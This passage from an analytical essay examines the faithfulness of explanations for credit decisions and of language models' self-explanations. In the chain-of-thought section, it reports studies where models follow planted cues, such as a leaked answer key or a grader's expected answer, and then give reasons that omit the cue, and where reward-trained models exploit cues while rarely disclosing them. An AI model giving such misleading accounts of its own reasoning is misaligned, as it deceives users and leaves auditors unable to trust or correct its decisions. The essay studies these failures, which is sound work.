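The theorem also does not rule out explanations that help with a single decision. The applicant with 590 points would have qualified with two late payments instead of four. By the theorem's standard, this counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex, because it describes only one other case. She would still learn one way she could have got the loan. But she could not assume that one late payment would also have been enough, unless the lender guaranteed that having fewer late payments never lowers a score.

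Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to explain one decision. They reply that explanation methods also examine the model's behaviour on other cases, and that nobody can judge a method well by looking at each explanation in isolation. That is a reasonable standard for methods, but an applicant who asks why she was refused may not need to learn about the rest of the model.

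The theorem also concerns what people can infer from explanations, so it doesn't limit what an examiner can learn by running the model. It doesn't measure how much explanations of real models reveal, and the researchers leave that question to future work. Lenders can restrict their models far more than "any smooth function" suggests. The researchers still doubt that current local post-hoc explanations are suitable for auditing or high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. Their doubt seems right for an auditor who has only the explanations, but less so for a lender answering one applicant's question.

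### When the lender chooses the method

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that has refused a customer has an incentive to give an explanation the customer cannot use against it. When methods disagree, a bank that can choose the method can largely choose which reason the customer is given.

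The bank can also choose the method's settings, the baseline and the model. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 possible counterfactuals for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations when they made the same prediction. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the baseline from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

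Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so outsiders can hardly prove that the bank chose the wrong one. The product of debt and late payments supports the first part of this argument, because nobody can say which of the two was the main reason without choosing a comparison. But specific claims can still be false. If the bank told the applicant that her income had counted against her, anyone with access to the model could show that her income had added 10 points.

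Much of the bank's freedom therefore lies in choosing which true statements to give. Huang and Grote call this explanation hacking when the statements are counterfactuals. Leonelli (2026) objects more broadly, in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This objection applies to LIME but not to a counterfactual confirmed by running the bank's model.

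### Testing the tools on refused applicants

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) is the closest thing to a test of explanation methods under lending rules. Blattner and Spiess worked with the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab to evaluate tools from several technology companies, along with open-source versions of LIME and SHAP. They first published the research in April 2022 and updated it in July 2023.

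They used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Every tool had to identify four features that drove each refusal. The underlying models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

The researchers did not know the correct reasons, so they used two indirect tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for other applicants with very similar values for the four features a tool had named and checked whether the model would refuse them too. If it approved them, something else must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. In both tests they compared the tools' choices with randomly chosen features, and in the perturbation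 test with closely correlated features as well.

The nearest-neighbour test can accept a false reason. Suppose a model penalises certain postcodes, but a tool attributes a refusal to the applicant's phone prefix, which the model never uses. Applicants with the same prefix mostly live in the same area, so the model refuses them too and the tool passes the test. The perturbation test would catch the mistake, because changing only the prefix would have no effect.

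Some tools did well on both tests for simple and complex models, while others picked features that did no better than correlated or even random ones. All the successful tools used SHAP and named the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size whether they raised or lowered the risk, worked well for simple models but not for complex ones. A refusal notice that ignores this difference can list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her.

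The successful tools also largely agreed with one another, which makes the disagreement problem look less serious than Krishna and colleagues' results suggest. For complex models, most of the remaining disagreements disappeared when Blattner and Spiess grouped related features. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another list payments 60 days late, but both belong under "mortgage delinquency". Grouping would not resolve the disagreement over the applicant with 590 points, because card debt and late payments are different reasons and require different action.

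In complex models, each feature had a small effect, so improving the four features that even a good tool named often reduced the predicted risk only modestly. In a separate task, the researchers asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often failed unless they involved many features or were unrealistically large. A notice can therefore name real influences on a refusal without giving the applicant a workable plan.

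The study could only rank tools against each other and against the comparison features, so it cannot show what share of the reasons were true. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they could not test how lenders turn features into the sentences applicants read. A lender could start with an accurate list of features and still pick a misleading sentence.

### What a lender could show an examiner

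A lender could start by committing to one explanation method before it makes any decisions, and recording the settings, the baseline, how it groups features and how it turns them into reasons. This would stop it from picking whichever explanation suited it for a particular applicant. But it could still have chosen a method that rarely names embarrassing features. An examiner could look for this by rerunning the explanations for a sample of refusals with another baseline and counting how often the main reason changes.

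The lender could also test each notice, but the test needs a baseline, and notices may pass too easily if the lender uses the same baseline to write and test them. Suppose the lender compares the 590-point applicant with all applicants and names card debt. Replacing her $5,000 of debt with their typical $1,000 raises her score to 606, so the notice passes. If the lender instead compares her with people who only just qualified, it names late payments. Replacing her four late payments with their typical one gives 605, so that notice also passes. Both notices fail if an examiner swaps the baselines, because she scores only 594 with the $4,000 of debt typical of people who just qualified, and 595 with the three late payments typical of all applicants.

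For this applicant, the lender can avoid the problem by saying more specifically that she would have qualified with two late payments instead of four, or with $2,500 of debt instead of $5,000. Both claims are true whatever the baseline, and an examiner can check them by running the model twice.

To do that, the examiner needs access to the model. Bordt and colleagues describe a minimal arrangement in which she can submit any case and receive the decision and its explanation, and a fuller one in which she also sees the source code and training data. Either way, she would need the exact version that made the original decisions. The lender should therefore keep old versions and applicants' data, and she should check that they reproduce the original scores.

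Bordt and colleagues argue that once an examiner can run the model, the lender's explanations are redundant and she should test the decisions directly, using data and tests she chooses. That is good advice for finding discrimination, since a lender has no reason to pick explanations that reveal it. But applicants still receive the notices and act on them, so someone has to check those too. If an examiner tests 300 randomly chosen notices and finds none false, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the notices are false by the same test.

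Regulation B, the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's consumer credit directive set no numerical threshold for faithfulness. Blattner and Spiess wrote in 2023 that American law had not generally required machine-learning models to meet defined transparency thresholds, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which tells lenders to validate their explanations, had not specified how.

A threshold would mean little unless the regulator also specified the test. The two notices about card debt and late payments pass or fail depending on the baseline, so a lender free to choose its own baseline could meet almost any target. A regulator could instead specify the claim each notice must make, such as that a particular change would have led to approval, and cap the share of notices in which that claim is false.

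## How is faithfulness tested when a language model explains itself?

Suppose the lender replaces its points system with a language model that approves or refuses each application and explains why. The model refuses the applicant from the flagged postcode and writes that her card debt is too high for her income. This explanation is clear and sounds reasonable, but it doesn't show whether her card debt affected the decision.

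Researchers test a large language model's self-explanations much as they test feature attributions, by changing something and running the model again. They do this because the model's output isn't a simple sum that an explanation could be checked against.

### Why self-explanations sound reasonable

Language models learn to write by predicting human text, which includes many explanations of decisions. That text probably contains far more loan refusals that mention debt than refusals that mention a postcode, so a model can easily cite debt when it explains a refusal, whatever led to its answer. Developers then usually train the model on human feedback, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* names both kinds of training as reasons why self-explanations are plausible. People's ratings do not measure faithfulness, so training on them can reward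 a convincing explanation even if it is unfaithful.

*From Plausible to Actionable* adds that language models tend to agree with their users. So if a loan officer hints in a question that the applicant borrows too much, the model may give that as its explanation.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes text in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text so far. If it gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. In a chain of thought, the reasoning comes first, and the model computes its answer from both the question and the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore be part of the computation, like the intermediate results someone writes down during long multiplication.

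A model's written reasoning may have no effect on its answer, because the question alone can be enough to determine the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer does not settle whether it is faithful. Reasoning can describe the computation correctly without having affected the answer, and it can leave out something important even when it did affect the answer.

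Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, which is often separate from the answer the user reads. A lender using such a model could have the hidden reasoning, the reasons in the visible answer, and a further explanation that an employee asks for later. These three texts can differ, and testing whether one is faithful gives little evidence about the others.

### Planting a cue

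The best-known test adds a cue that should be irrelevant and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In one version, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed a model several solved questions in which the correct option always came first. The model then tended to choose the first option for a new question, but its chain of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* shows how a model's reasons can change along with its answer. A model was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence about football. It first said yes, because throw-ins are common and a player like Silva could take one. When the order of the two answer options was swapped, it said the sentence was implausible, because midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would find it acceptable.

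Later versions of the test ask each question once without a cue and once with a cue pointing to a particular wrong answer. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and calculate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25 per cent of the answers it had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting such cues used them more but mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

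Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the cues ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

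The definition of faithfulness matters a great deal. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In a second procedure, he searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
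| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two procedures' results differ most for the professor cue, probably because the word search accepts any mention of a professor. In its chain of thought, a model can mention the professor and then write that it reached the same answer on independent grounds. Whether that counts as acknowledging the cue depends on how one interprets the stated reasoning. Shanklin and colleagues found the same difficulty in tests of feature attributions.

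Users who see only the answer learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the visible answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Some answers may omit the cue only because they are short. But a refused applicant would still see only the answer, because the lender would keep the reasoning. An auditor with access to both texts would do better, though not perfectly. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading cue and found no acknowledgement of it in either text in 11.8 per cent of them.

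Medical questions give similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When they added a hint naming a wrong option, GPT-5 chose that option in 74 per cent of cases, Claude in 80 per cent and Gemini in 85 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51 per cent. Because the hint stated that the wrong option was correct, a model might reasonably have treated it as information from the user. That could excuse the wrong answers, but not explanations that presented them as conclusions from the patient's symptoms.

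A cue test can provide strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. If mentioning a professor in the prompt reliably changes the answer, but the explanation cites only the symptoms, the explanation has left out a cause. Passing the test proves much less, because it covers only the cues the researchers thought to include. A model that always acknowledges the professor's influence may still fail to mention that a postcode affected its answer.

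The test also has nothing to measure once models stop following the cues. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen as models improve. The hints in the medical study still worked very well on models from 2025, so the problem depends heavily on the choice of cue.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues instead changed the chain of thought itself. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain after every sentence, starting with no reasoning at all, and asked the model to answer from what remained. If it gave the same answer regardless, the missing sentences had made no difference. Their score is roughly:

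dependence on reasoning = average, over all cuts, of the share of answers that changed

A second test uses another model to insert a mistake into one sentence of the original model's reasoning, then lets the original model continue from there. One question states that 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, which makes 7.2 per cent of the population. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67 per cent instead of 7.2, so it had used the sentence with the mistake.

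| Questions | Score when cutting | Score when adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science. For three of the eight sets, the whole chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time.

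The researchers also ran two tests for computation that the text might conceal. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve, so the model was not benefiting just from having more text to process. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, which makes it unlikely that the exact wording carried a hidden code. Both results concern one model from 2023 and may not hold for newer models trained specifically to reason.

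Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer without the reasoning, so people who need faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. For a hospital, that could mean accepting more wrong diagnoses to get reasoning that the model actually uses.

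These tests measure how the reasoning text affects the decision, which is only part of what a refused applicant wants to know. If the lender deletes the sentence about card debt from the reasoning and the model still refuses her, the debt may have mattered anyway, because it is still in her application. If deleting the sentence changes the decision, the sentence mattered, but something else may have caused the model to write it. Her postcode might make the model describe an ordinary debt as alarming, and that description might lead to the refusal. The reasoning would pass the test even though it omits the postcode's role.

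*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found cues that worked in a similar way, sometimes leading the model to include false steps or skip options it would otherwise have considered. In one case, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. The paper separates a cue's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect, and argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue.

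This is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned cue as proof that the reasoning played no part. Reasoning that omits a cue can be faithful about the last stage of the process and still be badly incomplete. In a loan refusal the omission would be serious, since American lenders may not leave out a principal reason. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes locating the cue's influence by rerunning the model's reasoning from different points. This can show whether the cue distorts one early sentence or gradually biases many. It could help a developer repair the model, but it would not make the original refusal notice complete.

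### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

An applicant mainly needs to know whether the facts named in her notice affected the decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test this by measuring how much each concept in a question (a piece of information such as a candidate's age) affects the model's answer.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 per cent. In both versions, its explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

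To measure this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test then answers every version 50 times. A concept's effect is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change, which the researchers measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if the proportions of each answer stay the same and grows as they move apart:

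effect = average over the changes of Σ new share × ln(new share / original share)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The researchers also record how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the concepts' effects, so it is 1 when the two are proportional.

Suppose the lender's language model approves the applicant's file in 20 per cent of runs. The table shows invented results for three changes to the file.

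| Change to her file | Runs that approve her | Effect | Explanations that cite this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged postcode | 70% | 0.583 | 0% |
| No card debt | 25% | 0.007 | 95% |
| Average income | 10% | 0.037 | 60% |

The correlation is about −0.95 because the explanations cite card debt most and never cite the postcode. Three concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues combine information from many questions.

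They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These estimates are rough. The interval for GPT-4o on medical questions, for example, runs from 0.05 to 0.65. A higher score doesn't mean that a model's failures are less harmful. On the social questions, GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training, which makes models decline to choose when a question mentions someone's social identity.

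In one medical case, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07). A doctor who read the explanations would have looked for errors in her vital signs instead of in the assessment of her mental state.

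Two studies from 2026 use a simpler version of this test, removing the stated reasons from the question one at a time. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing a step of the explanation from the question changed only about 10 per cent of answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a named concept changed the answer 23.3 per cent of the time overall, 21.2 per cent when the original answer was correct, and 39.8 per cent when it was wrong.

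Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify those answers with plausible medical language. That is possible, but redundant evidence could also explain the results. A patient with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and a model that used all three could still recognise pneumonia if any one of them were removed. Removal tests had the same weakness in the earlier example of the postcode and the phone prefix.

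Random variation could also produce the gap between right and wrong answers. An unsure model sometimes changes its answer even when the question stays the same, and the test counts that change as proof that the removed concept mattered. Bolla and colleagues found that models tended to get higher faithfulness scores on questions they answered less consistently, as one would expect if random changes inflated the scores. To rule this out, a tester needs to run the original question many times too, as Matton and colleagues did.

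Their study gives a reason not to rely on agreement between models. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma gave the same answer to 94 per cent of the questions, but only about 9 per cent of the concepts they cited overlapped. A single model also cited largely different concepts when it answered the same question repeatedly. If a hospital asks a second model to confirm a diagnosis, that model may give the same diagnosis but cite different reasons. Bolla and colleagues describe their scores as suitable for screening models, but not for certifying them.

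### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the lender's model refuses people because of card debt, someone who reads its explanation should expect it to approve a similar applicant without that debt. Researchers can ask people to make these predictions, but large studies now often use other language models instead.

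Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took pairs of similar records from real datasets, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. Five other language models saw the tested model's answer for the first record and predicted its answer for the second, both with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

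gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or a third. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. By task, the average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest for predicting diabetes, at 43 per cent.

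This is the best evidence that self-explanations from current models contain information about their behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the models' own computation. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on a model explaining itself. Much of that benefit may come from knowledge that all these models share, such as the causes of diabetes.

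Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average, so it may not be enough where every explanation has to be reliable.

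None of these experiments covers actual lending or legal decisions. Two of the datasets in Mayne and colleagues' study come closest, one on whether Americans in the 1994 census earned over $50,000 and one on the results of a bank's marketing campaign. On the income data, explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed between the two records, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. This is mildly reassuring about hidden discrimination, but predicting someone's income is different from deciding whether to lend to them.

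A tester can also ask a model directly which edit would reverse its answer, then make that edit and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of suggested edits that reversed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits stayed close to the original text.

The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Lanham and colleagues, whose larger models looked less faithful. A model can ignore its written reasoning and still be good at finding an edit that changes its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on clinical models, likewise argues that explaining the current answer and knowing what would change it are separate abilities that need separate scores. Other results on size are mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that larger Qwen models did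 better, but they saw no clear trend among commercial models.

### Looking at the model's activations

All of these tests compare inputs, written text and answers. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to see a model's internal reasoning, so they could not know whether the chain of thought matched it. An independent check would have to look inside the model.

One possible check is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a piece of information in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. Young mentions work that searched the activations for information about whether an answer is correct when the chain of thought did not contain that information. In the loan example, a probe might detect the flagged postcode in the activations while the model writes about card debt.

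But information can be present without affecting the decision. A model that reads the whole application will probably represent the postcode somewhere. To find out whether the postcode matters, a researcher has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the decision changes. This is another perturbation test, so the researcher again faces the problem of choosing replacement values. The alteration may also disturb other information stored in the same activations.

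A lender that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so it would depend on the developer to check them. Interpreting activations also takes specialist knowledge, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes. A researcher could have another language model describe them in plain words, but someone would then have to test whether that description is faithful. Activations can help reveal a reason that the explanation left out, but researchers cannot yet read a complete account of a loan decision from them.

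### Should explanations be judged by their use?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that existing perturbation tests suit language models badly. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the result. A model may also ignore the question and rely on what it learned in training, so it can still label a review positive after a tester has removed every positive word. The paper therefore proposes also judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them.

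The paper proposes having models present arguments for people to weigh, without treating those arguments as reports of how the models reached their answers. A clinical system might set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers could then measure whether doctors who use it make fewer harmful mistakes.

This proposal is sensible for doctors, who can check an argument about a patient against the patient. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists partly supports it, although the participants did not reliably notice incorrect medical arguments. The proposal works much less well for people who receive decisions made by others. The refused applicant can act on the card-debt notice by paying off her card, so the notice would score well if the lender asked her whether she knew what to do next. Only a test of faithfulness would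 show that paying off the card would not help her.

The paper accepts most of this objection. It calls usefulness a complement to faithfulness and agrees that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But its proposal still needs the tests it criticises, because somebody has to find out which explanations are safe. The paper also concedes that a model giving the same answer without the features it cited can be evidence that its explanation was unfaithful. It is better to deal with random variation by repeating the tests and with unnatural edits by using realistic ones, as Matton and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues try to do.

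A second objection is to the paper's claim that language models have no access to the process behind their answers. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, which suggests that some models may have a little access. The paper reports no experiment on either point, and it accepts that self-explanations alone are not enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human oversight.

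### Could a self-explanation be the official reason?

A lender should not give a language model's explanation as the reason for refusing credit unless it has tested that explanation. Regulation B requires the lender to state the factors it actually considered, and the experiments show that current models often leave out factors that changed their answers. Good average results would not be enough, because each applicant needs the reason in her own notice to be true.

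The lender could treat the explanation as a draft and test its claim. In the invented example, removing her card debt raised the approval rate from 20 to 25 per cent. With 100 runs of each version, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the lender should not send the card-debt notice. Changing the postcode raised the rate to 70 per cent. The model's explanations never mentioned the postcode, so the lender would discover its effect only by testing factors they left out.

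Repeated runs also show that the model approves this applicant one time in five, so her refusal depended partly on chance. An explanation about debt or postcodes would not convey this. The lender could fix the model's settings so that it gives the same answer each time, but slightly rewording her application might still change the result.

An examiner would need the exact model that made the decision. The lender may be unable to keep that model if a supplier runs it and updates it without notice. Young could not rule out such an update when he tried to explain why his results for DeepSeek-R1 differed from Anthropic's.

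Another option is to compute the answer from the written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues proposed having a language model translate a question into a short program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program faithfully shows how the computer calculated the answer, but it does not explain why the language model wrote that program. If the program deducts 50 points for a postcode, an applicant can see and dispute the deduction but cannot see why the language model chose 50.

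## Do interpretable models remove the conflict?

A lender has to test its refusal notices because they are separate from the model and can misdescribe it. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes using a model whose calculation is itself the explanation. If the lender shows an applicant the whole calculation, the explanation is faithful by construction.

Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder rule would require institutions that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. Neither rule guarantees that the applicant can follow the calculation or that the lender decides on the score alone.

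### From points to curves

The loan model that gave the refused applicant 575 points is a points-based score, so its sum and pass mark explain the decision completely. But such scores are often crude, because they give everyone in a broad band the same number of points.

An additive model is more flexible. It has a curve for each input, reads off the height of each curve for the person in question, and adds up the heights. To predict a probability p, it usually works with the logarithm of the odds:

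ln(p / (1 − p)) = base + f₁(input 1) + … + fₘ(input M)

Each curve depends on only one input, so a single chart shows everything the model does with that input. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs.

Suppose a model predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die. It starts at −2, adds 0.8 for the patient's age and subtracts 0.3 because she has asthma. The total is −1.5, which corresponds to an 18 per cent probability of death. Without asthma, the total would be −1.2 and the probability 23 per cent. If the hospital admits only patients above 20 per cent, it sends this patient home because she has asthma.

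### The asthma rule

Real models have learned this pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld that treatment.

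The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients. It was trained on the same records, so it had probably learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that error, but they could not tell what other errors the network contained.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with, and its chart for asthma showed the false reduction in risk. Doctors could correct that term without changing the rest of the model.

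The model was readable, but spotting its error still required knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The statement "asthma lowered your predicted risk" is faithful to the model, and a reader without medical training might well believe it. Even trained readers can miss such errors, as most of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues did.

### SCHUFA publishes its points

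In 2026 the credit agency SCHUFA made its scoring readable. It stores data on about 68 million people in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). On 17 March it replaced a system that used about 250 data attributes with one that uses 12 published criteria, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, says the old system used only around 100 attributes.

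SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. Each criterion contributes points to a total between 100 and 999. The table shows the maximum points for each criterion, as listed in mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, and an invented example. The woman in the example moved house a few months ago, and at least four companies outside banking, such as online shops, have made inquiries about her in the past year.

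| Criterion | Maximum | Who gets the maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | People with none | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more | 81 |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years or more, or no credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 117 | People with none | 117 |
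| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 99 | People with none or one | 0 |
| New instalment loans, past year | 66 | People with none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of instalment loans | 61 | People with a short term or no loan | 61 |
| Instalment loan record | 19 | People who repaid a loan properly | 19 |
| Mortgage | 55 | People who have one | 0 |
| Identity check | 38 | People who have completed one | 38 |
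| Total | 999 | | 751 |

Her 751 points count as "good", a class that runs from 709 to 775. If she had not moved from her address of 20 years and the companies had not inquired, she would have had 944, well inside the top class. With the move alone she would have had 850, and with the inquiries alone 845. Both scores are still in the top class, so she dropped a class only because of the two together. She can work all this out with pen and paper, whereas someone refused on the basis of a black-box model would need access to the model to do the same.

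People can also check some of the agency's claims about the score. SCHUFA states that it cut the weight of inquiries to around 20 per cent, from 40 per cent in its previous bank score. In the table, the two criteria that count inquiries carry 216 of the 999 points, or about 22 per cent.

The points do not show how SCHUFA arrived at them, a criticism that Apfelpage's *SCHUFA startet ihren neuen Score* reports. SCHUFA says it uses the address criterion because people who have lived somewhere only briefly are statistically more likely to have trouble paying. That may be true, but someone who adds up her points can't tell whether the higher risk justifies 94 points or 30.

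SCHUFA's public explanation also gives no figure for how accurately the new score predicts defaults. The agency could compare the two scores' accuracy by calculating both for the same past customers and publishing how many in each class later defaulted. Until it does, the reform shows that a national agency can publish a readable score, but not how much accuracy, if any, is lost by doing so.

### True explanations that people reject

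Consumer advisers have recorded many complaints about the new score. The vzbv report examines cases from March to May 2026 that were chosen because they were striking, so it can't show how common the problems are. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695, which is rated only "acceptable". Another asked what his home had to do with his finances.

The second man's complaint resembles one the postcode notice might provoke. He knew that SCHUFA had counted his home against him, so he could object to its use. Under the old system he might have blamed something else.

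Other people could not explain why their rating had suddenly dropped. They could add up their points to explain the new score, but they had no list of points for the old one, and SCHUFA had told consumers that the two scores were not directly comparable. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question of how far SCHUFA had to explain its calculation, according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026).

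A readable score also makes errors easier to find, though not necessarily easy to correct. One man in the vzbv report disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he supplied an official certificate, which he would have had to pay for.

The list of criteria can also mislead people. SCHUFA says that age is not one of them (Biallo, 2026). But the oldest bank contract, the oldest credit card and the current address are together worth up to 244 points, and each earns more points the longer a person has had it. A 22-year-old who opened an account and got a card at 18 has had both for four years, so he cannot get full points for either. The score does not use his age, but he would be wrong to conclude that his age makes no difference.

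### Does readability cost accuracy?

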